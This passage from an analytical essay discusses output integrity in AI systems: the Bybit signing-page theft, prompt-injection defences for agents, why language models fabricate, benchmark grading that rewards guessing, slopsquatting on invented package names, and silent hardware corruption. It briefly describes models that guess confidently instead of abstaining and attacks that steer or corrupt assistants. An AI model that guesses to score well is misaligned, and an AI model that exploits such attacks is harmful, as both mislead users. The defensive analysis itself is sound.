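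Accountants call this comparison reconciliation, and it takes judgement because records often differ for legitimate reasons. Suppose a bank's books say it holds £5,000 at another bank, but the other bank's statement says £5,600. Payments totalling £500 that the first bank has recorded but the other has not yet processed explain most of the gap. The first bank then has to investigate the remaining £100. Reconciliation works only if the two records have separate origins, because a statement the bank printed from its own ledger would repeat the ledger's errors.

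Reconciliation also finds mistakes after the fact, which is good enough for accounts that the bank can correct but of little use for payments that nobody can reverse. The last protection for those payments is often a person who reviews and approves them.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, by showing its staff false information about what they were approving. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, according to *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026).

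Bybit kept much of its customers' money in a "cold" wallet, which is normally offline, and occasionally moved some of it to an online wallet. Three people had to sign each transfer, using a web page run by another company, Safe. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that the attackers tricked a Safe developer, took over the developer's computer and used it to get into Safe's cloud storage. Investigators cited in Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* concluded that the attackers altered the page's code two days before the theft. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that the investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself.

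Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the method from the altered code:

1. The code worked normally for Safe's other customers and became active only for Bybit's wallet and signers.
2. When a signer opened a routine transfer, the code saved a copy of it and sent a different instruction to the signer's own wallet to be signed.
3. Once the signer had approved, the code put the original description back and kept the new signature. The next signer therefore also saw a routine transfer.
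4. With three signatures in hand, the attackers submitted the substitute instruction to the Ethereum network themselves.

The substitute instruction called a function named "transfer", which moved no funds but overwrote the stored address of the cold wallet's controlling program. The wallet then ran the attackers' program, and the attackers emptied it of 401,347 ether (Ethereum's currency) and other assets.

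The signers' one chance to notice was on the small hardware devices that held their keys. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an investigator who said that they approved the transaction without verifying the full details there. Rivas and colleagues are more forgiving, since the devices could at best have displayed the instruction as long, barely readable strings of characters. The most telling difference was a single digit marking the type of operation, and Bybit had legitimately approved an operation of that type in January.

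Almost every formal control at Bybit worked. Three authorised people gave genuine signatures, and the network confirmed that the signatures matched the instruction. Separation of duty protects against one dishonest employee, but here three honest employees relied on the same false page, so their approvals amounted to a single check. The wallet's design also violated the principle behind Clark and Wilson's rule E4, that the people who run a procedure should not be able to change it. The signatures that could spend money could also replace the program that controlled the spending.

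A payment device from the 1980s avoided the problem of the false page. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a sealed hand-held unit with its own small screen. A clerk typed in a payment, and the device calculated an authentication code for it only after two officers from separate teams had checked the details on that screen. The officers saw the same figures that the device used in the calculation, and no outside website could alter the device. It broke some of Clark and Wilson's rules, since clerks never had to identify themselves, but auditors accepted it and businesses used several thousand units.

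Bybit could have gotten similar protection in other ways. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can only make transfers, and an internal service that checks each transaction against preset policies. The Wilson Center suggests simulating a transaction before signing to see where the money would go, and delaying large withdrawals.

### What the controls presuppose

All these controls depend on someone having defined what valid data is. Double-entry bookkeeping requires debits to equal credits, and an overdraft limit sets how far an account can fall below zero. Bybit had no enforced rule that money from its cold wallet could go only to its other wallets. With such a rule, a computer could have refused the instruction that caused the loss without understanding how the trick worked.

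They also require a procedure that someone competent has examined and approved. Biba assumed this when he left the problem of incorrect programs to others, and Clark and Wilson explicitly required it. A rule doesn't protect integrity if the program that applies it is faulty or if an attacker can replace that program.

Finally, a rule about the form of the data cannot establish that the data is true. That requires checking the data against an independent reference, such as the cash in the drawer, the deposit slip or the RGL250's screen. Independence matters as much as accuracy, because a reference that shares its source with the record will share the record's errors.

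A bank's assistant that reports balances can have all three. The rule is that the answer must equal the ledger balance, a short program can check it, and the ledger is separate from the model. An assistant that advises on whether to change careers has none of them.

### Could a language model be a transformation procedure?

Suppose the bank wanted to let a language model read customers' messages and enter the payments they request directly in the ledger. Under rule C5, someone would have to certify that the model handles every possible message properly. Testing cannot establish that, because even if every message were only twenty words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible messages.

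Ordinary programs have just as many possible inputs as a model, but a reviewer can read the code. A line that rejects any payment larger than the balance covers every amount. Nobody can yet read a model's billions of weights in this way, so reviewers have to rely on testing a sample of inputs. If the model handles 10,000 test messages without a mistake, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a bank with a million messages a day, that allows up to about 300 wrong entries a day. The estimate also assumes that real messages resemble the test messages, but an attacker will deliberately send some that don't.

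*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) explains why the difficulty is hard to remove by design. An agent has to read untrusted material to make decisions, so the material can sway its judgement even when the agent never mistakes it for a command. The paper argues that decisions should depend only on the content relevant to the task, whatever else an adversary adds. This requirement is close to rule C5 applied to judgement, and testing samples cannot prove that an agent meets it either.

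This standard does not require banks to have bug-free software or clerks who never make mistakes. Certification is a human judgement that can be wrong, and Clark and Wilson did not treat the clerk as a transformation procedure. They treated the clerk's input as unconstrained data, which a certified program checks before it reaches the ledger. A language model can fill the clerk's role. It can propose a payment or draft an answer, and a conventional program can decide whether to accept it. A model could even write that program, provided that somebody then certified the code.

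A check for the false balance is easy to build. The model can write a sentence with a gap where the amount belongs, and a program fills the gap from the ledger. Alternatively, the model can write the whole sentence, and a program compares the amount with the ledger and blocks the answer because it gives £1,240 instead of £240.

Recent designs for AI agents follow this pattern. *PerMIT* (2026), a scheme for protecting an agent's stored memory, allows a value to be used in a sensitive action only if it exactly matches text from a trusted source or text that the user has confirmed for that purpose. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a validator can convert untrusted text into a value of a fixed type, such as an amount of money, before the agent acts on it. According to the paper, this does not guarantee that validators check everything they should or that the agent does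 its task correctly.

Its caution is justified, because an answer can contain only correct figures and still be wrong. "You have £240, which will cover your £900 rent" would pass a check that compares each amount with the bank's records. The bank could add a rule for that mistake, but it cannot write one for every false sentence a model might produce.

A second language model could read the sentence and would often notice the error. Its verdict would still be unconstrained data, because nobody can certify the second model either. *PerMIT*'s machine-checked proof about actions assumes that whoever approves a value does so correctly, and the paper acknowledges that a language model acting as verifier can violate this assumption. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which proposes security controls for agents, likewise accepts that a trusted validator can reach a wrong conclusion and that a person can approve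 a misleading request. *PerMIT* also assumes that the user's display is accurate, the assumption that failed at Bybit.

Separation of duty can guide the use of several models. If programs took over preparing, approving and issuing cheques, Sandhu wanted there to be three separate programs, with no programmer able to modify all three. Two copies of one language model do not meet that standard, because they share a developer and training and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Models from different developers would be more independent, although they may have learned from much of the same text.

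Some outputs have no reference to check against. If the bank asks a model whether a customer's explanation for a missed payment is convincing, no ledger holds the answer. The bank can keep the model's opinion on file, marked as unconstrained data, and leave the decision to an employee who has read the customer's letter.

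## Fabrication: false outputs with no attacker

The bank's assistant can invent a balance of £1,240 without a fraudster, a planted page or a faulty chip. Whether this is an integrity failure depends partly on why models fabricate, because a defect the developer could have removed is easier to call a breach than a fixed feature of the technology.

### Why models fabricate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace fabrication to both stages of training. In the first, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. They compare this with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid, and prove that a model that would judge badly must also produce false statements.

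Any language model can act as the judge. It gives every statement a probability, so one can accept the statements above a cut-off and reject the rest. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones, with sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. The cut-off is 1/|*E*|. The judge's test consists half of valid statements and half of false ones picked at random. Then:

*g* ≥ 2*j* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

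Here *g* is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and *j* is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often such statements really occur. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could predict text better by raising or lowering those probabilities.

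Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are false. The model has no information favoring any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one. It is wrong only about the true half of the test, so *j* is 1/2. No statement is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. By the formula, at least 363/364 of the model's answers must be false. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, almost exactly the minimum.

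Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to fabricate on at least 20% of birthdays after the first stage of training. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models rarely get it wrong. The reasoning draws on Alan Turing's method of estimating the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far. The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, so real data should lead to more fabrication.

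Other fabrications come from a model's limitations and disappear when the model improves. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Language models receive text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in writing before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

*Artificial Insecurity*, a series on AI and the triad by the digital rights organisation Access Now, cites research suggesting that such errors are technically inevitable. Kalai and colleagues disagree, because their formula implies errors only for models with a small δ. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates, although it is a badly calibrated imitation of human text. Developers can train a model to decline when it lacks a fact, even though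 they can't give it every fact.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training reduces fabrication, and developers could use it to teach models to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests limit this reduction by rewarding guesses. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. When a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that abstains has none.

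Their remedy is to include a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table works this out for a model that is 60% or 80% likely to be right.

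| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the model should answer if it is 80% likely to be right and abstain if it is 60% likely. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A bank could set the threshold for balances at 0.999, with a penalty of 999 points, while a film service could use 0.5. The threshold is one way to quantify "correct enough for its expected use", which Schneier left vague.

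Kalai and colleagues added an experiment to the version of their work that *Nature* published in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models released in 2025. They then tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Judging from the scores, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions. Its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the version with the safeguard lower.

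When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved all four models' scores. Without the safeguard, every model scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by refusing every question. Telling a model the penalty for errors was therefore not enough to stop it guessing. The experiment shows that common grading discourages developers from adopting safeguards. It doesn't show how much fabrication the grading has caused. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring rules.

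### How often recent models fabricate

Published rates differ widely because the tests count different things. One long-running test asks models hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, models get no documents or tools, and a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

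The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all its answers, so a model that refused every question would score zero. The lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of questions wrongly. That is a hallucination rate of nearly 70% (22 out of 32), which means it usually guessed when it didn't have the correct answer.

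*HalluHard* (2026) describes a test closer to professional use, with 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Models must cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge reads each source in full. Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated in about 60% of cases without web search and just over 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with web search fabricated in about 30%. The researchers made the questions difficult on purpose, and newer models have since replaced both of these, which date from late 2025.

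Neither test can predict how often a bank's assistant would invent a balance. The question is easy and the assistant can consult a ledger, so it should invent answers much less often, but the bank would have to measure how often it does so in real conversations.

### The argument that fabrication violates integrity

The argument for classifying the invented balance as an integrity violation has three premises:

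1. An output has integrity only if it is as correct as its users reasonably expect.
2. A customer who asks for her balance reasonably expects the right figure.
3. The figure of £1,240 is wrong.

The conclusion follows from these premises, so rejecting it means rejecting one of them. The third is a fact. The second is strong when the output is a bank balance and weaker when it comes from a general chatbot that displays a warning about errors, and it fails when a user asks for a short story.

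Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Schneier accepts it in *The Age of Integrity*, and SC Media quotes him as saying at the 2026 conference that integrity "is about being correct". Access Now goes further and considers wrong answers the most relevant integrity problem for language models, ahead of tampering. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security controls, also treats inaccurate AI output as an integrity issue.

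Access Now's own definition gives this view little support. It requires data to be "trustworthy, complete" and free from accidental or unauthorised changes. The invented balance is complete and nobody changed it, so only the word "trustworthy" supports the view. Courtney and Ware's 1989 definition is a better basis because it makes users' expectations the standard.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* takes a middle position. It classifies a failure as a safety problem if no attacker interfered and as a security problem if one did, but it applies the triad to both, so the invented balance violates integrity without being a security problem. The paper also points out a difficulty for the first premise, which is that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a system that answers questions of every kind. For example, an assistant could correctly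 describe your next meeting as the one after your current meeting, which would be useless to you.

### Attackers, accidents and specifications

Many security specialists would object that security presupposes an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines a security problem by three elements: something of value, a weakness, and someone who intends to exploit it. It classes wrong medical advice caused by gaps in a model's training data as a safety problem, and the invented balance is the same kind of case. The paper separates the two kinds of problem because they need different tools, just as a checksum suits random noise and a message authentication code suits tampering.

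But the triad has always covered accidents. Title 44 refers to improper modification or destruction of information and doesn't mention an attacker. A power cut makes a cash machine unavailable just as sabotage does, and banks keep copies of their ledgers partly in case of fire. Lin and colleagues even write that a recipient uses a checksum to verify a message's "integrity" against noise. Their distinction between safety and security still leaves accidents within integrity.

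This reply answers the objection about adversaries but doesn't cover fabrication. In the accidents that the triad traditionally covers, such as a flipped bit, correct information becomes wrong or disappears. When an AI invents a balance, the ledger is undamaged and still reads £240. Clive Robinson, a reader who commented on *The Age of Integrity*, argued that integrity means only that data arrives without meaningful change, so unchanged garbage has integrity.

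A second objection is that an integrity failure requires a departure from a specification, and a fabricating model hasn't departed from one. Mathematics strengthens this objection, because a well-calibrated model must make errors about facts it could not learn. A model that never made them would be failing at its pretraining objective.

Whether a false output counts as a malfunction depends on whose specification one uses. The customer is using a finished assistant, and Kalai and colleagues describe post-training as the stage that should stop a model from producing confident falsehoods. The bank presumably also required the assistant to report the balance in the ledger, and by that requirement £1,240 is a malfunction. When a general chatbot invents a stranger's birthday, the error is harder to call a malfunction because the developer never specified how accurate the chatbot should be about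 birthdays.

The claim that fabrication is an integrity failure is therefore easiest to defend when somebody has set a requirement for correctness. Relying only on written requirements would reward companies for promising nothing, which is a good reason to keep the words "reasonably expect" in the first premise. A bank's customers can reasonably expect a correct balance even if the bank leaves accuracy out of its specification. Calling a fabricated answer an integrity failure still doesn't settle whether it is a security incident or whether the bank must report it.

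### Accuracy in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats accuracy separately from integrity. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase personal data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for. Its "integrity and confidentiality" principle requires appropriate security, including protection against unlawful processing and accidental loss or damage.

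The EU's AI Act makes a finer distinction, with separate requirements in Article 15 for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Robustness includes resilience to errors and faults, and cybersecurity means resilience to outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The bank's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but the categories fit its failures. An invented balance is an accuracy problem, a flipped bit is a robustness problem, and a planted page or hidden instruction is a cybersecurity problem, though all four are integrity failures in the broad sense.

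In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The murders and the sentence were invented, but the reply included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. The complaint relied on the accuracy principle. To rely on the integrity principle, noyb would have had to argue that OpenAI's security was inadequate, although nobody had broken in and no stored record of a conviction had changed.

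An earlier noyb complaint, from 2024, was about a public figure's date of birth, the same kind of fact that Kalai and colleagues use to explain fabrication. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. The right to correction assumes a record to correct, but with a fabrication there may be none, because the model can produce a new date each time someone asks.

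Supporters of the broad sense can reply that a law's headings allocate duties rather than define concepts. The GDPR puts integrity and confidentiality under one heading, though they are different properties. Its accuracy principle also depends on the purpose of the data, much as the broad sense depends on expected use. This reply is fair, but the law still makes the integrity label less necessary in Europe, at least for falsehoods about people. The accuracy principle doesn't cover facts that a model invents about software.

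### Invented package names

Programmers routinely install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. AI coding tools sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Trying to install one usually produces an error message and wastes little time. But almost anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who learns which nonexistent names models tend to generate can publish malware under one of them and wait for programmers to install it. This technique is known as "slopsquatting".

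In 2025, Spracklen and colleagues found that commercial models invented 5.2% of package names and open-source models invented 21.7%, according to a summary by OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for the security of open-source software. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeats the experiment on five newer models, with 199,840 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers checked every name against the live registries and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model. Open models no longer did worse than commercial ones, and every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript.

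Invented package names are dangerous because models repeat them. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could target those names without knowing which model a programmer uses. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed, and someone registered malware under another suggested name after the experiment. But some of the 23 names may have reached the models through old code or security warnings that mentioned the packages, in which case the models were repeating outdated information rather than inventing names. The 23 names also don't show that any attacker chose a name because a model had suggested it.

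Invented names can also spread without an attacker. Aikido, a security company, found the nonexistent npm package "react-codeshift" in instructions for AI agents in 237 code repositories. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Agents that followed the instructions tried to download the package, until an Aikido researcher registered the name to keep attackers from using it. Aikido also describes an earlier experiment in which a harmless package under the invented name "huggingface-cli" received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

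These attacks are a hard case for the strict sense of output integrity. The attacker doesn't touch the model, its training data or its input, and the intended system produces the recommendation and delivers it unchanged. The recommendation therefore has integrity in the strict sense, yet a programmer who follows it installs malware. In the broad sense, the recommendation is an integrity failure even before any attacker has seen it.

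Opponents can compare the case to typosquatting, an older attack in which someone registers common misspellings of popular package names. Aikido describes slopsquatting as the AI version of this. Nobody considers a programmer's typo an integrity violation, since it only gives the attacker an opportunity. The security failure happens when someone publishes malware under the misleading name.

The comparison is good, but it leaves out a difference in who can fix the problem. A company that sells a coding tool can have it check names before recommending them, but nobody can stop people from mistyping. Under CERT/CC's definition, a tendency to invent package names is a vulnerability if it lets someone violate a security policy, such as a rule against installing unapproved code, although software vendors have their own rules about which AI flaws count. The incident occurs when someone installs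 the malware, so not every invented name is an incident. Fabrication can therefore be a security problem even though it begins without an attacker.

### What grounding and citation checks can verify

Grounding means giving a model source material and requiring its answer to follow from that material. A grounding check compares the answer with the material, and a citation check opens the sources the model cites. Both are forms of reconciliation, so both depend on a good reference.

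A citation check can establish that a source exists and contains a particular passage. This alone would catch the invented cases that lawyers have submitted to courts. Access Now cites a study that found more than 22 such American cases in two months. Checking whether the passage supports the claim is harder because it takes judgement. The evaluator in *HalluHard* had to read whole documents, including PDFs, to decide whether models had represented them correctly.

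Neither check can show that the source is true. If the planted help page leads the bank's assistant to report £1,240, a check against everything the assistant read will pass that answer, because it follows from the page. A faithful summary can also mislead by omission even if every sentence passes a citation check, for example by reporting a rule from the bank's terms without the exception on the next page.

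*HalluHard* shows that a model with web search can still misuse the material it finds. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons to expect errors even with search. Ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful, and search doesn't help with mistakes such as miscounting letters.

Asking a model the same question twice needs no outside source and exposes many guesses, as the experiment with GPT-5 showed. It misses mistakes that the model makes every time. Asking several different models is better, but a unanimous vote among five models would still let through 104 package names that don't exist.

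A coding tool can easily check each package name against the registry, an independent reference, and reject any name that isn't there. This check works until an attacker registers a fabricated name, after which the lookup succeeds and the tool accepts the malware. A company gets better protection from a list of packages that its own engineers have reviewed, because an attacker can't add a package to that list by registering its name.

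## Silent corruption: faults in hardware, software and delivery

Silent corruption, a fault that raises no error, can also give the bank's customer the false balance of £1,240. The cause can be a defective chip or a bug in the software that runs the model. A company that serves a different model without saying so produces much the same effect.

### Chips that miscalculate

Engineers used to treat silent errors mainly as rare accidents, such as radiation flipping a bit. Two reports from 2021 showed that some processors simply calculate wrongly. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reported that tests of hundreds of thousands of Facebook's servers found hundreds of faulty processors. One processor core correctly gave 142 as the whole-number part of 1.1⁵², but gave 0 instead of 156 for 1.1⁵³. A program that used the same function to calculate file sizes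 got a size of zero for some files and skipped them, so they went missing from a database. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google.

The faulty core made the same mistake every time, so repeating a calculation on it and comparing the results would not have revealed the error.

Silent corruption appears to be worse in the chips that train and run AI models. Meta (2025) puts it at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for older, radiation-type errors. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, from the clusters of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. It also cites Meta's figures for training on 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed every 2.78 hours and silent corruption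 caused 1.4% of the failures. At that rate, silent corruption caused a failure about every eight days.

Testing new chips doesn't solve the problem, because chips wear out. Only a quarter of ByteDance's cases appeared in tests before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared around a year later. Standard diagnostic tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, since many fail only on particular operations or ranges of numbers. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair flipped ones, didn't detect the errors either, because they arose in the circuits that do the calculations.

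Memory errors that the hardware detects can visibly stop work, which makes them availability failures. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory errors too large to correct interrupted one of Meta's training runs 72 times in 54 days. Silent errors are also still a problem. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among three kinds of failure that Meta's engineers had to resolve when they added AMD chips alongside their Nvidia ones.

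### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, with one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the exponent bits hold the whole number *e* and the fraction bits hold a fraction *m* between 0 and 1, the weight is

*x* = (−1)ˢ × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *m*)

A weight of 0.5 has *s* = 0, *m* = 0 and *e* = 126 (01111110 in binary). The table shows how much the effect of a flip depends on which bit flips.

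| Bit that flips | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fraction bit | *m* becomes 1/128 | about 0.504 |
| Largest fraction bit | *m* becomes 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | *s* becomes 1 | −0.5 |
| Smallest exponent bit | *e* becomes 127 | 1 |
| Largest exponent bit | *e* becomes 254 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Ko and colleagues flipped bits at random in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. At one flip per billion bits, or roughly 130 flips across all the weights, the model's score on a multiple-choice test fell to the level of guessing in every trial. In a smaller model, a single flip in a critical position did serious damage.

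Most individual faults are harmless, however. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected faults into calculations while models answered questions. In one example, accuracy stayed between 80% and 93% for bit flips in every position except the largest exponent bit, where it fell to 63%.

The errors that matter most for integrity lie between these extremes. For *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Only about 1% of the silent errors produced infinity or "not a number", which software can catch most easily, and the rest produced values that looked like ordinary numbers.

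An attacker can also cause bits to flip, which damages a weight in the same way as a fault in a worn chip. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. Researchers have also demonstrated it on GPU memory.

Faults during training are harder to trace. ByteDance's engineers restarted one training run ten times from the same saved point. In six of those runs, the model's prediction error suddenly jumped, at varying steps. A programming mistake would normally cause a failure at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. According to Meta, smaller errors can take weeks or months to show.

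If nobody notices the corruption, the finished model has weights its developer never intended, much as it would if someone had tampered with the training data. Its answers have integrity in the strict sense only if the "intended system" means the model the developer tested and released. This reading is more practical because no undamaged copy exists for comparison.

### Three bugs in the delivery of Claude

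Correct weights on healthy chips can still produce the wrong output. In August and early September 2025, three software faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains them:

- **Misrouting.** From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer context. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share was 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and about 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.
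- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on servers using Google's AI chips, called TPUs, sometimes gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and errors appeared in code.
- **Lost candidates.** When a model picks its next word, a program first narrows the choice to the most probable candidates. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for this. A fault in the compiler, the software that translates code for the chip, made that method return completely wrong results in some conditions, and the most probable word could disappear from the list. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault until engineers removed it in August, believing that they had fixed the cause.

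The lost-candidates bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores held up. With the compiler fault, the same prompt could also work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware, which made users' complaints look contradictory.

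Rare faults are also hard to detect statistically. Suppose a healthy server passes 70% of test questions and a misconfigured one passes 60%. If 16% of requests go to the misconfigured server, the overall score is 68.4%. Distinguishing that from 70% takes about 13,000 questions per version, for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. If only 0.8% of requests go to the misconfigured server, the score is 69.92%, and the test takes about five million questions per version.

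Direct checks of each component need far fewer trials. A commenter quoted by InfoQ said the most interesting part of the story was the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. Anthropic has since replaced the approximate method with an exact one, added tests for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

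Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the new complaints to three product changes. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning and later added an instruction to keep answers short, which cut one evaluation score by 3%. Another change introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour.

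To users, all three looked like a model getting worse. Only the deletion violated integrity in the strict sense, because Anthropic chose the other two settings. This distinction determines whether an investigator should look for a departure from the design or a poor design.

### Substituted models and overloaded services

A company that sells access to a model can save money by serving a smaller model or a compressed copy of the original. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed by about three quarters, but it rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values. Many answers stay the same, so a customer may never notice the substitution.

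*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) defines execution integrity by what the "relying party" intended, meaning whoever depends on the result. By that standard, a company that sells one model and deliberately serves another violates integrity in the strict sense, even though every machine does what the company told it to. If the contract lets the company choose the model, the switch is not a violation.

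Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and it blamed the 2025 problems on bugs alone. Customers of any provider have to take such a promise largely on trust, because a bug, a smaller model and a bad answer that came up by chance can look the same to them.

An overloaded service can also give wrong answers without warning. If the bank's program waits two seconds for the ledger at a busy hour and then carries on without the figure, the assistant may guess the customer's balance. The bank's monitoring still shows a prompt, successful reply. If the program had stopped and told the customer that her balance was unavailable, she would have been inconvenienced but not misled.

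Whether the guess violates integrity in the strict sense depends on how the bank designed the assistant. If engineers deliberately let it answer without a lookup, it worked as the bank intended, and the guess violates integrity only in the broad sense. If they required a lookup and a timeout caused the assistant to skip it, the guess violates integrity in both senses. A bank can avoid the problem by letting the assistant give a balance only after a successful lookup.

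### Checking where an output came from

The most direct check is to repeat the calculation on another machine. Checking every calculation this way roughly doubles the computation, and the method works only if machines without faults give identical results. They often don't, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

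ByteDance made its training system run operations in a fixed order, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. It could then give two halves of a cluster the same data and compare short codes computed from their results. Zheng and colleagues report that this check adds 3% to the running time, and that the system has dealt with 40 incidents. Computing a code after every operation instead adds 684% to the running time.

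Repeating only part of the calculation takes less computing time but misses more faults. The method in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 63% of injected faults in one small model and 71% in another, with false alarms on 0.061% of steps. It caught just over 40% of faults that affected only ten numbers. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that recomputing the latest training step after a suspicious update limits the damage effectively in models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

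Checksums offer another saving, because most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a chip multiplies *A* by *B* to get *C*:

*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], *C* = [19 22; 43 50]

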